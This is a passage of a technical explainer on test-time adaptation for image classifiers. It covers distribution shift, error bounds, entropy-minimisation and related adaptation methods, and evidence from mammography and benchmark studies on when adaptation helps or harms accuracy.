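# Test-Time Adaptation and Whether the Size of a Distribution Shift Can Bound Prediction Error

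## A trained model, shifted inputs and no labels

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of machine-learning techniques that change a model after its release, using only the inputs it receives in use and none of the correct answers. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so its developers know how accurate it is on similar data but know little about its accuracy on other data. In use, the cameras, hospitals, weather and people differ from those in the training data, and accuracy usually drops. Engineers call this difference a distribution shift. TTA is meant to recover some of the lost accuracy, but it does not always work, and a bad update can make the model worse. Anyone who has both the training inputs and the new ones can measure how far apart they are. This measurement could serve as a safeguard if the size of the shift limits how many mistakes the model can make,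 but how far it does so depends heavily on the assumptions one accepts.

### A new scanner

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system that scores mammograms and flags a woman for recall when the score passes a threshold. In past images from Britain's National Health Service, the system flagged 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer one, a gap the team attributed to distribution shift. In the winter of 2023–24, the team ran the system silently alongside the human readers at two London services, with thresholds chosen on data from about 2016. After two weeks it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

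Nobody knew then how many of the extra flags were mistakes. The system typically returned its reading within about 18 minutes of the scan, but the full cancer outcome, as the study defined it for the older images, takes up to 39 months to establish. So the team used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy and raised the threshold, which lowered the two rates to 6.7% and 10%. The team made this correction by hand, with colleagues' decisions to compare against. TTA automates this general kind of correction, often after every batch of images.

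A recall rate can also look reassuring while the model fails. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a different commercial system to Swiss screening images, using the same threshold for three makes of scanner. The system caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens and GE machines, but 65.7% (23 of 35) on a Philips machine. It flagged only 5.0% of the women scanned on the Philips machine, against 23.5% on the Siemens. A manager who saw only the flags would have seen a light workload. Blum and colleagues could identify the missed cancers because they had the radiologists' diagnoses and a year of records from the regional cancer registry.

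Moving the threshold repairs only some failures. In the London trial, the system still ranked women with cancer above women without it about as well as it had on the older data, so the main problem was the threshold. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026, *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*) trained five standard image networks on each of three public collections of retinal photographs and tested them on the other two. These networks ranked eyes less accurately on the new collections, where the probability that a diseased eye scored above a healthy one was 0.702, down from 0.913 on the original collection. Choosing a new threshold using labels for a tenth of the new images raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes) only from 0.616 to 0.639.

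### The deployment protocol

In the usual TTA set-up, developers train a model on labelled examples from a source distribution, the population of input-label pairs that the training data represent. After release, the model receives batches of unlabelled inputs from a target distribution, the population it faces in use. For each batch, the TTA method uses the current model and the new inputs to compute an updated model, and it must return predictions immediately, before anyone learns the right answers. The update may alter the model's parameters, the inputs or the outputs. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026), for example, uses batches of 200 images, allows one update per batch and carries the altered model over to the next batch.

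The training data are often unavailable at this stage. A hospital that buys a classifier does not receive the patient records used to train it, and a small device may not have room to store training data. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call a method source-free if it needs only the released model and the incoming data. They also describe intermediate cases, in which the developer provides a summary such as the average feature values of the source images. The distinction matters for measuring a shift, which requires something to compare the new inputs with. Some methods also relax the time pressure by collecting the whole target set and making several passes over it before they predict anything, which is an easier problem than the one in the clinic.

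### Risk

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, given the true label, and the risk of a model is its expected loss under a distribution. In symbols, for a model h and a distribution P over inputs X and labels Y,

R_P(h) = E_P[ loss(h(X), Y) ].

With zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. The same model has one risk under the source distribution and another under the target. Developers can estimate source risk from labelled examples held out of training, but they can't estimate target risk this way because they have no target labels.

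Error rate is a crude measure when one outcome is rare. Cancers made up 1.7% of the cases in Kelly and colleagues' large retrospective sample, so a program that recalled nobody would have an error rate of only 1.7% but miss every cancer. Other losses can penalize a missed cancer more than a needless recall. Zero-one loss is still the standard choice in the theory, but most of the bounds hold for any loss that stays between fixed limits.

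### What can shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored in two ways. The first combines how often each input occurs with how likely each label is given that input. The second combines how often each label occurs with how the inputs with that label are distributed. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these parts changes.

Under covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs change while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In the textbook example, foggy photographs become common, but a lorry in fog is still labelled a lorry.

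In label shift, the frequency of each class changes but its appearance stays the same, as when a clinic starts to receive sicker patients. In conditional shift, the probability of a label given the input changes. If specialists at two hospitals apply different criteria for glaucoma, the same photograph can be labeled "glaucoma" at one and "normal" at the other.

Label shift usually causes conditional shift. The probability of a label given an input changes, even though the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 90% of mammograms with cancer and on 10% of those without. If 1 woman in 100 has cancer, about 8% of women with the shadow have it. If 1 in 10 has cancer, half of those with the shadow do.

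Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. Kelly and colleagues point to new scanners, human readers who had begun recalling women less readily, and a rise in the share of women with cancer during the later weeks of the trial. The chest X-ray and retinal benchmarks in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also combine changes in scanner, disease prevalence and population. A theorem that assumes pure covariate shift therefore describes a simpler situation than most hospitals will face.

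### A two-state example

The bounds in this field are easier to compare on numbers small enough to check by hand. Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, use a world in which the input X is either 0 or 1 and so is the label Y. The label equals the input except for a 2% chance of a flip. Only the frequency of the inputs differs between source and target:

| Input | Probability in the source | Probability in the target | Probability that the label is 1 |
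|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| X = 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

This is pure covariate shift, because the last column applies to both distributions. The shift is also large, since the rare input has become the common one.

Three prediction rules are enough here: "always 0" predicts 0 for every input, "always 1" predicts 1 for every input, and "copy X" predicts the value of the input. "Always 0" can represent the model that a developer released, and the other two can represent models that an update might produce.

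The source risk of "always 0" illustrates the definition. The input is 0 with probability 0.8, and the rule is then wrong only if the label flips, which contributes 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The input is 1 with probability 0.2, and the rule is then wrong unless the label flips, which contributes 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196. The source risk is the sum, 0.212, or 21.2% of source cases. This calculation uses both the input frequencies and the label probabilities, but unlabelled data provide only the input frequencies.

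### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee, in the sense that matters here, is an upper limit on risk that holds with a stated probability, under stated assumptions, and whose every term someone can compute. The simplest specimen involves no shift at all. Take a rule fixed in advance and test it on n labelled examples, drawn independently from the source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ

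source risk ≤ observed error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Suppose "always 0" gets 2,120 of 10,000 source examples wrong. For δ = 0.05 the square root is about 0.012, so the limit is 21.2% + 1.2% = 22.4%. The 95% refers to the random choice of examples. If many people repeated the test on fresh samples, at most one in twenty would compute a limit below the true risk.

Each part of the definition is necessary. Without the probability, an unlucky sample would refute the claim. Without the assumptions, the claim would be false, and the assumption that fails in deployment is the one about where the examples come from. For example, 10,000 labelled source cases can support a limit on source risk, but by themselves they can't support one on target risk. The terms must be computable because a formula can be true but useless. Target risk never exceeds source risk plus the difference between the two,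 but nobody can evaluate that difference without target labels. Many theoretical bounds have a milder version of this problem because they contain one term that the user must guess.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model fixed before the test, but an adapted model depends on the data used to adapt it. A bound on the adapted model's error must therefore either use fresh data or hold simultaneously for every model the update could have produced.

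A bound can satisfy all these conditions and still be useless. With a single labelled example, the square root above is 1.22, so the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, which every error rate already satisfies. Such a bound is called vacuous, which *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) glosses as "excessively loose". A bound well below 100% can also be of little use. On a problem with two classes, guessing by coin toss has an error rate of 50% under any distribution, so a bound of 50% guarantees only that the trained model does no worse than guessing.

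### From shift size to error

The question can now take an exact form. Let d be a measure of the shift, computed from source inputs (or a stored summary of them) and unlabelled target inputs. Is there a function B such that

target risk ≤ B(source risk, d)

for every source and target that the assumptions allow, with B low enough to be worth having? One can ask this about the released model, or about the model after an update. The choice of d is open, since there are many distances between distributions and they behave differently. The constant function B = 1 always qualifies, which is why the last condition is there. Niu and colleagues conclude from the existing theory that TTA has no universal guarantee, only results for particular objectives, update rules and data streams. So most of the interest lies in which assumptions buy a limit, and how tight a limit they buy.

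Test-time adaptation clearly improves average accuracy on a standard benchmark, but that average doesn't limit the error in the one condition a deployed model faces. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran three methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs degraded with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, which gives 75 conditions of 10,000 images each. Mean accuracy rose by between 12.2 and 13.3 percentage points. Yet each method did worse than the unadapted model in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, including the lightest fog, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate.

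The other related problem is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model can have a high error rate. In the source of the two-state example, a model that always predicted 0 with 78.8% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and wrong 21.2% of the time. Accuracy and calibration are easy to confuse because they often worsen together under shift. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained simple classifiers of white blood cells on top of 15 existing image networks and tested them on images from other laboratories and scanners. Accuracy scores, nearly perfect on images from the original source, fell by 34 to 72%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.004 to 0.35. With labels from the new site, they could shrink that gap to 0.07 by temperature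 scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so the recalibrated classifiers made the same mistakes.

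## How test-time adaptation methods change a model

Temperature scaling does not change any predicted class, so a method meant to reduce errors has to change something else. It can change the averages the network uses to rescale its internal signals, some or all of the network's weights, the input, or the final scores. This choice determines how much the method can correct, what it needs at test time, and how much damage a bad update can do.

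### Replacing the stored averages

An image network passes each picture through a stack of layers, and each layer computes numbers called features. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale every feature before the next layer uses it:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γ·x̄ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, while γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. After release, the layer normally uses the μ and σ stored from the training data. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replaced the stored values with ones computed on the test images, which requires no labels or further training.

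Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the next layer classifies a positive normalised value as "lorry" and a negative one as "car". A car with a raw value of 8 is normalised to −1, and a lorry with a raw value of 12 to +1. Fog then lowers the raw values to 5 and 7. The stored statistics normalise these to −2.5 and −1.5, so the layer classifies both vehicles as cars. A foggy batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and normalising with these statistics gives −1 and +1 again.

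A handful of images gives unreliable averages, so Schneider and colleagues also mixed the two sets of statistics:

μ = N/(N+n) · μ_source + n/(N+n) · μ_test,

with the same weights for the variance. The batch has n images, and N sets how many images the stored values count for. With N = n = 16, the mean in the example is 8 and the variance 2.5. The foggy lorry then gets −0.63 and still counts as a car, so the protection against a noisy batch costs part of the correction.

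They tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption as CIFAR-10-C to 50,000 photographs of 1,000 types of object. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images, and to 50.7% when the statistics came from all the images with a given corruption. But a much larger network, first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, did slightly worse with the new statistics.

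The method works fully only if the shift merely moves and stretches each feature and the batch has roughly the usual mix of classes. If every vehicle in the foggy batch is a lorry, the batch mean is about 7, and the model classifies around half the lorries as cars because they fall below that mean.

Schneider and colleagues also compared error with the size of the shift, measured as the Wasserstein distance between the source and test statistics. This distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Larger distances went with more errors. Within one type of corruption, a straight line fitted to this relation predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 percentage points on average. A line fitted on a different corruption from the same category, such as another kind of blur, was off by 5 to 15 points. So the same distance can correspond to quite different error rates, even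 among corruptions that look alike.

### Entropy minimisation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, kept the new statistics and also trained γ and β during use. These make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. The loss that Tent minimises is the entropy of the predictions:

H(p) = − Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one class, and reaches its maximum, ln C, when the probability is even across C classes. It serves as a proxy loss, a label-free quantity that a method minimises in place of the error.

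For each batch, Tent goes through these steps:

1. The network processes the images, with μ and σ computed afresh in every normalisation layer.
2. It returns its predictions.
3. Tent averages the entropy of those predictions and computes its gradient with respect to every γ and β.
4. It moves γ and β a small step against the gradient, leaves the other weights alone and carries the result over to the next batch.

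By default, then, an update comes too late for the images that produced it.

Suppose a model gives an image raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83. For simplicity, this example applies a gradient step of size 1 directly to the scores to reduce entropy. The scores become 2.28, 0.86 and −0.14, the probabilities become 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, and the entropy falls to 0.70. The calculation is the same whichever class is correct, so the step improves the prediction if the first class is correct but lowers the true class's probability from 0.24 to 0.18 if the second is.

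A step like this can't change the top class of an image adapted on its own. Predictions change because all the images share γ and β. Suppose a positive score means "lorry", two images score 1, a third scores −0.1, and the only adjustable parameter is a shift added to every score. The two confident images dominate the gradient of the average entropy, so a step of size 1 raises every score by 0.12. The third image now scores +0.02 and is classified as a lorry. This helps if the confident predictions are right and the doubtful images resemble the confident ones.

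Tent's error rate on ImageNet-C was 44.0%, against 49.9% with new statistics alone. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the unadapted network had an error rate of 40.8%. New statistics reduced this to 17.3% and Tent reduced it to 14.3%, so most of the improvement came from the new statistics. When Wang and colleagues let Tent update all the weights, it never beat the unadapted model.

Tent minimizes entropy because confident predictions are more often correct. That pattern compares different images under one model, but Tent also assumes that changing a model to lower its entropy will lower its error. The evidence for this assumption is weaker. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, entropy and supervised loss both fell in most of the 75 conditions, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. On one shift between digit datasets, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

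### Safeguards for entropy minimisation

EATA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, leaves some images out of the update. It drops images with entropy above 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes, and gives more weight to the most confident of the rest. With three classes the cut-off is 0.44, so the image in the example above would have no influence. EATA also skips images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones, because they add little. On ImageNet-C with severe noise, the entropy filter cut the error from 71.6% to 65.7%. Adding the similarity filter lowered it to 65.0%, and EATA then computed gradients for only 19,121 of the 50,000 images.

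The other part of EATA is a penalty against forgetting:

β Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i°)²,

where β here sets the strength of the penalty, θ_i° is the original value of a parameter and ω_i is its importance. To estimate importance, EATA runs a few hundred unlabelled, source-like images through the original model, treats its predictions as labels, and averages the squared gradient for each parameter. This quantity is known as Fisher information. The penalty presumes that someone can supply such images and that the original model mostly classifies them correctly. An extension in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) adds terms that are meant to keep the adapted model's confidence realistic.

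The filters still let through some images with large, misleading gradients. SAR, which Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe and extend in *Adapt in the Wild*, therefore looks for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the entropy. Instead of the entropy E(Θ) at the current parameters Θ, it minimises the worst value nearby:

max E(Θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

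SAR computes the gradient and takes a trial step of length ρ uphill. It then recomputes the gradient there and uses it to update the parameters from before the trial step. If the running average of the entropy falls too low, SAR restores the parameters the model had before adaptation, because a model that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence has almost no entropy. The paper recommends networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute their averages within each image, so other images in the batch can't distort them.

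The 2025 extension, SAR², tries to catch this collapse earlier, inside the network. It keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class and adds two penalties. One discourages redundant features. The other feeds the average of all the class averages to the classifier and measures ln C − H(p′), where p′ is the resulting prediction. A balanced classifier should give every class equal probability for this input and score 0, while one that puts all the probability on a single class scores ln C, or 1.10 with three classes. In one difficult test, where images arrived in an unbalanced class order and the model carried its updates forward, SAR² was 21.9 percentage points more accurate than SAR. The class averages still depend on the model's own predictions of each image's class.

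Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, changed the objective itself, since filtering leaves it possible to reach zero entropy by giving a constant answer. ZeroSiam inserts a small linear layer h between the features and the classifier. The classifier produces one prediction, p_o, from the features after they pass through h, and another, p_r, from the features directly. The loss is

H(p_o) + D(p_o, p_r),

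where D measures the disagreement between the two predictions. The gradient of D treats p_r as a fixed target. At the start h changes nothing, so the predictions agree. As entropy minimisation pushes p_o towards an extreme, it moves away from p_r and the penalty grows. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the entropy settles above a positive minimum, which excludes a constant answer given with full confidence. The theorem limits the entropy from below and says nothing about the error.

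Across five networks under the most severe corruptions, with images presented in class order, average accuracy was 29.0% without adaptation, 30.9% with Tent, 38.8% with SAR, 40.7% with EATA and 52.9% with ZeroSiam. ZeroSiam's lead was much smaller when 15 corruptions were mixed together, with 44.2% accuracy against EATA's 42.9%.

In another experiment, ZeroSiam raised average accuracy on the full set of images from 29.0% to 52.0%, even though each network was adapted using only images it had originally misclassified. The usual explanation, that entropy minimisation reinforces predictions that were already right, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

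### Test-time training with a second task

Entropy comes directly from the predictions that need correcting. An earlier approach, test-time training, gets its signal from a separate task whose answers are available for free. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle. Their network has a shared lower part, θ_e, and two branches: θ_m for recognising the object and θ_s for recognising the rotation. Before release, they trained everything together on the sum

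l_main(x, y; θ_e, θ_m) + l_rotation(x; θ_e, θ_s).

When a new image arrives, the method rotates it, adjusts θ_e to lower the rotation loss, and then classifies the image using the adjusted θ_e and the original θ_m. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on cropped and flipped copies of one image and discards the changes afterward. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

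This method works with one image at a time, but it requires control over the original training. A hospital can't apply it to a classifier that was trained without a rotation branch. The method also depends on the gradients of the two tasks changing θ_e in similar ways, and this condition helps determine when adaptation does harm.

The benefits on video frames varied by object. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% with the jointly trained network left fixed to 21.6% with the standard version, but accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues consider the rotation task less meaningful for aeroplanes, presumably because a photograph can show one at almost any angle. Niu and colleagues' survey lists newer versions that replace rotation with filling in hidden parts of the image or matching different views of it. These still need the second task to be relevant to the first, and many need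 preparation during training.

### Pseudo-labels, averaged teachers and partial resets

Sun and colleagues saw no harm in a model forgetting the source distribution. On 13 of 15 corruptions, their online version beat a domain adaptation method that had the labelled source data and the whole unlabelled test set in advance. They attributed this to their model being free to forget the source distribution. Forgetting makes sense when images like the source data never return, but a car that drives out of fog needs the abilities it had before.

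Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed CoTTA for such changing streams. It keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher's predictions serve as pseudo-labels, which stand in for the missing true labels, and the student learns to match them by minimising

− Σ y′_c ln p_c,

where y′ is the teacher's prediction and p the student's. If the student supplied its own pseudo-labels, this would be Tent's entropy. The teacher instead changes slowly, as a moving average of the student's weights:

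θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student.

With α = 0.99, for example, a jump of 1 in a student weight moves the corresponding teacher weight by only 0.01, so one bad batch has little immediate effect on the pseudo-labels. Errors that persist in the same direction still accumulate in the teacher's weights.

CoTTA also checks how confident the unadapted model is about each input. When confidence is low, it averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of the image. Wang and colleagues treat low confidence as a sign of a large shift. Confidence therefore serves as a rough measure of shift size that needs no source images, but it fails on inputs where the unadapted model is confidently wrong.

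CoTTA also resets a small random selection of the student's weights to their source values at every step. This lets it update the whole network without drifting indefinitely, but it requires storing the original weights. A successor, PETAL, summarised in *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), uses Fisher information to choose which weights to restore. More recent methods in the survey re-initialise the model adaptively, or backtrack when its predictions become inconsistent.

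### Methods without gradients

Computing gradients takes memory, and some devices can't do it because their weights are fixed or their arithmetic is low-precision. T3A, one of the methods in the survey by Niu and colleagues, keeps the feature layers unchanged and replaces the final classifier. It builds a prototype for each class from the features of test images and assigns a new image to the class with the most similar prototype. This changes no weights, but a wrongly assigned image can distort a prototype and affect later predictions. The method also needs the classes to form separate clusters in the new data.

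Output adjustment changes only the final probabilities. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives

p′_c ∝ p_c · q_c / π_c,

where π_c is the frequency of class c in the source and q_c its frequency in the target. For the women with a shadow on their mammogram, when cancer goes from 1 woman in 100 to 1 in 10, the formula multiplies the 8% probability of cancer by 10 and the other 92% by 0.91, which after rescaling gives 50% each. The correction is exact, but someone has to know q. In their account of SAR's successors, Niu and colleagues mention a method, ROID, that simply takes all classes to be equally common in the target, which would be a bad assumption in cancer screening.

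FOA, from Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, changes the input instead. It works on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. FOA adds a few more such lists, called a prompt, and searches for values that improve the result. For each batch it draws several random prompts, runs the network with each, scores the results, and shifts the next draw towards the better prompts. The score to minimise is

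entropy + λ Σ ( ‖μ_test − μ_source‖ + ‖σ_test − σ_source‖ ),

where the sum runs over the layers and λ sets the balance. The second term is a measured distance between source and target features, so FOA uses the size of the shift as part of its proxy loss. It also moves the final features in the direction from the test average to the source average.

The source averages can be computed from a small sample, and 32 unlabelled images were enough for ImageNet. On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, FOA reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for Tent. A low-precision version of FOA reached 63.5% with an estimated 208 MB of memory, compared with 5,165 MB for Tent. The distance term is based on the assumption that predictions are good when the averages are close to the source averages. But when the mix of classes changes, the averages should differ even for a perfect model.

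Adjusting prompts also allows test-time adaptation of vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. The survey traces this approach to TPT, which makes many altered copies of a single image, averages the model's predictions for them, and adjusts the text prompt by gradient descent to lower the entropy of that average, while keeping the original network frozen. TPT depends on the alterations preserving the image's class, but cropping can remove the object being classified.

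### What the methods need and what they return

| Method | What it changes | Source material beyond the model | Gradients | Inputs per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New batch statistics | Averages in normalisation layers | None | No | Preferably 8 or more |
| Tent | Those averages, plus scales and shifts | None | Yes | A batch |
| EATA | As Tent | A few hundred unlabelled images | Yes | A batch, or a window of recent images |
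| SAR | Scales and shifts | None | Yes, twice | One or more |
| ZeroSiam | Scales and shifts, plus an added layer | None | Yes | One or more |
| Test-time training | Shared lower layers | Control over the original training | Yes | One or more |
| CoTTA | All weights | None | Yes | Whatever arrives at each step |
| T3A | Final classifier | None | No | One or more |
| FOA | Input prompt and final features | Averages from about 32 unlabelled images | No | A batch |
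| TPT | Text prompt | None | Yes | One, in many altered copies |

The September 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues recommends changing as little of the model as the expected shift requires, and avoiding large, lasting updates when the feedback is poor or the updates can't be undone. Where mistakes would be serious, it prefers methods that learn from external feedback, such as a robot's success at a task or a person's correction. Such feedback contains information about right and wrong answers that unlabelled images lack.

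Without test labels, the methods in the table must rely on quantities computed from the inputs and the model's own outputs. Most minimise a proxy loss, while those that recompute averages or build prototypes follow a fixed rule. Both approaches are meant to reduce prediction error, but they return only predictions and sometimes a changed model, with no upper limit on that error. SAR's reset comes closest to a safety check, but low entropy triggers it whether or not the predictions are wrong. Deciding whether to keep an update requires a separate test.

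As an extreme case, suppose that "always 0", "always 1" and "copy X" in the two-state example each assign probability 1 to their predictions. All three then have an entropy of 0, so Tent's loss is the same for each, even though their error rates on the target are 78.8%, 21.2% and 2%.

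## When adaptation raises the error

A real update makes a small change to a partly correct model, which is less extreme than switching between the zero-entropy rules of the two-state example. A short calculation shows when such a change helps.

### The one-step condition

Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters, ψ(θ) for the proxy loss and ℓ(θ) for the task loss, which compares predictions with the true labels. The error rate itself is unsuitable for ℓ here, because it jumps when a prediction flips and is flat everywhere else. The usual replacement is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. A TTA step of size η moves the parameters against the gradient of the proxy loss:

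θ′ = θ − η ∇ψ(θ).

To first order, the task loss then becomes

ℓ(θ′) ≈ ℓ(θ) − η ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇ψ(θ)⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. A small enough step lowers the task loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. The proxy loss falls in both cases.

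A step in a good direction can still be too long. If M limits how fast the gradient of the task loss can change, then

ℓ(θ′) ≤ ℓ(θ) − η ⟨∇ℓ, ∇ψ⟩ + (η²M/2) ‖∇ψ‖².

The last term grows with the square of the step size. Sun and colleagues derived their condition for test-time training from an inequality of this kind. Suppose ℓ is smooth and convex, both gradients have norm at most G, and their inner product exceeds some ε > 0. Then, by the inequality above, a step of size ε/(MG²) lowers the task loss by at least ε²/(2MG²).

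The true label enters through ∇ℓ. For the earlier image, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the scores is (−0.28, 0.14, 0.14), whichever class is correct. The gradient of the cross-entropy is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. The inner product of the two gradients is therefore +0.14 if the first class is correct and −0.28 if either of the others is, so finding its sign requires the label.

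Averaging over many such images doesn't settle the sign either. The model gives the first class a probability of 67%. If that class is correct for 67% of similar images, and the other two are also correct as often as predicted, the positive and negative products cancel exactly. So, to first order, sharpening each prediction separately helps only if the model was underconfident. In a network, the images also affect one another through shared parameters, so the overall sign depends on all their labels together.

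Sun and colleagues give a small case in which the missing piece is easy to isolate. Their toy model is a linear network with one output for the main task and another for the self-supervised task. For an input x, the inner product of the two gradients is

(error on the main task) × (error on the second task) × (v·w) × ‖x‖²,

where v and w are the weights of the two outputs. At test time everything except the first factor is known. Adaptation helps if the model errs in the same direction on both tasks and v·w is positive, but finding the direction of the main error requires the answer.

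### Measuring the sign with labels

Benchmark images have labels, so researchers can compute the inner product afterwards. Sun and colleagues did this for the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. The average inner product correlated with the improvement in test error at 0.93 for standard test-time training and 0.89 for the online version. Their theorem doesn't cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex, but its condition predicted success well here. The change in entropy, which can be computed without labels, was a much weaker predictor in the Tent experiments.

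The inner product can also change sign while the images stay the same. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured it for Tent on ImageNet-C, divided by the squared length of the task gradient. They varied how strongly images of the same class were clustered in the stream, using a parameter whose smaller values mean more clustering.

| Order of the images | Alignment of the gradients | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions on which Tent helped |
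|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | +0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| Parameter 0.1 | +0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| Parameter 0.01 | +0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
| Parameter 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

Only the order of the test images differs between the four rows, so any distance between the training images and the whole test set is the same in all four. A distance computed batch by batch would change with the clustering, but it would not separate the change in classes from the corruption. Adaptation's dependence on the test stream is also a security problem, since someone who controls part of the stream can steer the updates.

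In these experiments, the sign of the alignment separated success from failure, but a larger alignment did not mean a larger gain. On shuffled streams, the alignment was 0.066 for CIFAR-10-C and 0.705 for CIFAR-100-C, yet Tent gained 23.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and 14.1 on CIFAR-100-C.

The alignment also depends on the model. Corti, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation*, compressed two image networks by removing or merging parts of them. They then adapted the networks to CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C with and without labels, changing the same parameters both times. Accuracy stayed high with labels, but without them it fell further behind as compression increased, especially on ImageNet-C. Good settings of the adjustable parameters therefore still existed, but adaptation with the proxy loss increasingly failed to find them. In some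 cases the model's predictions had become almost uniform and the proxy gradient was very weak. In others the proxy gradient pointed against the supervised one, even after very light compression.

### Equal entropy, unequal accuracy

The one-step condition is local, but adaptation takes many steps. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the final value of the proxy loss separates good runs from bad ones. They used DeYO, an entropy method that also filters images by how much a prediction changes when the method destroys the shapes in the image. They ran it five times on the most severe zoom blur in ImageNet-C, one image at a time, changing only the random seed.

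Over the five runs, final entropy varied between 0.241 and 0.249, and accuracy between 32.9% and 45.1%. The most accurate run had an entropy of 0.247, while another run reached a slightly lower entropy, 0.241, but an accuracy of only 34.6%. The runs moved similar distances from the original parameters and ended about half that distance from one another.

All five runs had the same original model, settings and shift. An upper limit on error computed only from those things must cover the worst run, so it can't be lower than 67.1%, even for the run whose error was 54.9%. Adding the final entropy to the calculation would hardly help, because the runs ended with such similar entropies. To address this problem, Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters, push them apart during adaptation and average their predictions. This improved accuracy by 2 to 3% in the single-image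 setting, but it doesn't check whether the averaged prediction is right.

### Classes that merge before the first update

The most damaging outcome of entropy minimisation is collapse, in which the model puts nearly every input in one class. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, argue that the cause is often present before adaptation begins. A trained network places images of each class in a separate region of its feature space, and its final layer draws boundaries between the regions. A shift can push part of one class across a boundary into another class's region. Methods like Tent do not update the final layer, so entropy minimisation pulls the merged group together on the wrong side of the boundary. The model then assigns more uncertain images to the favoured class, and the next update starts from a more skewed model.

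Nielen and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to images from others. They computed the following figures on images that they had held out of adaptation:

| New data | Class | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
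| ImageNet-C, most severe fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

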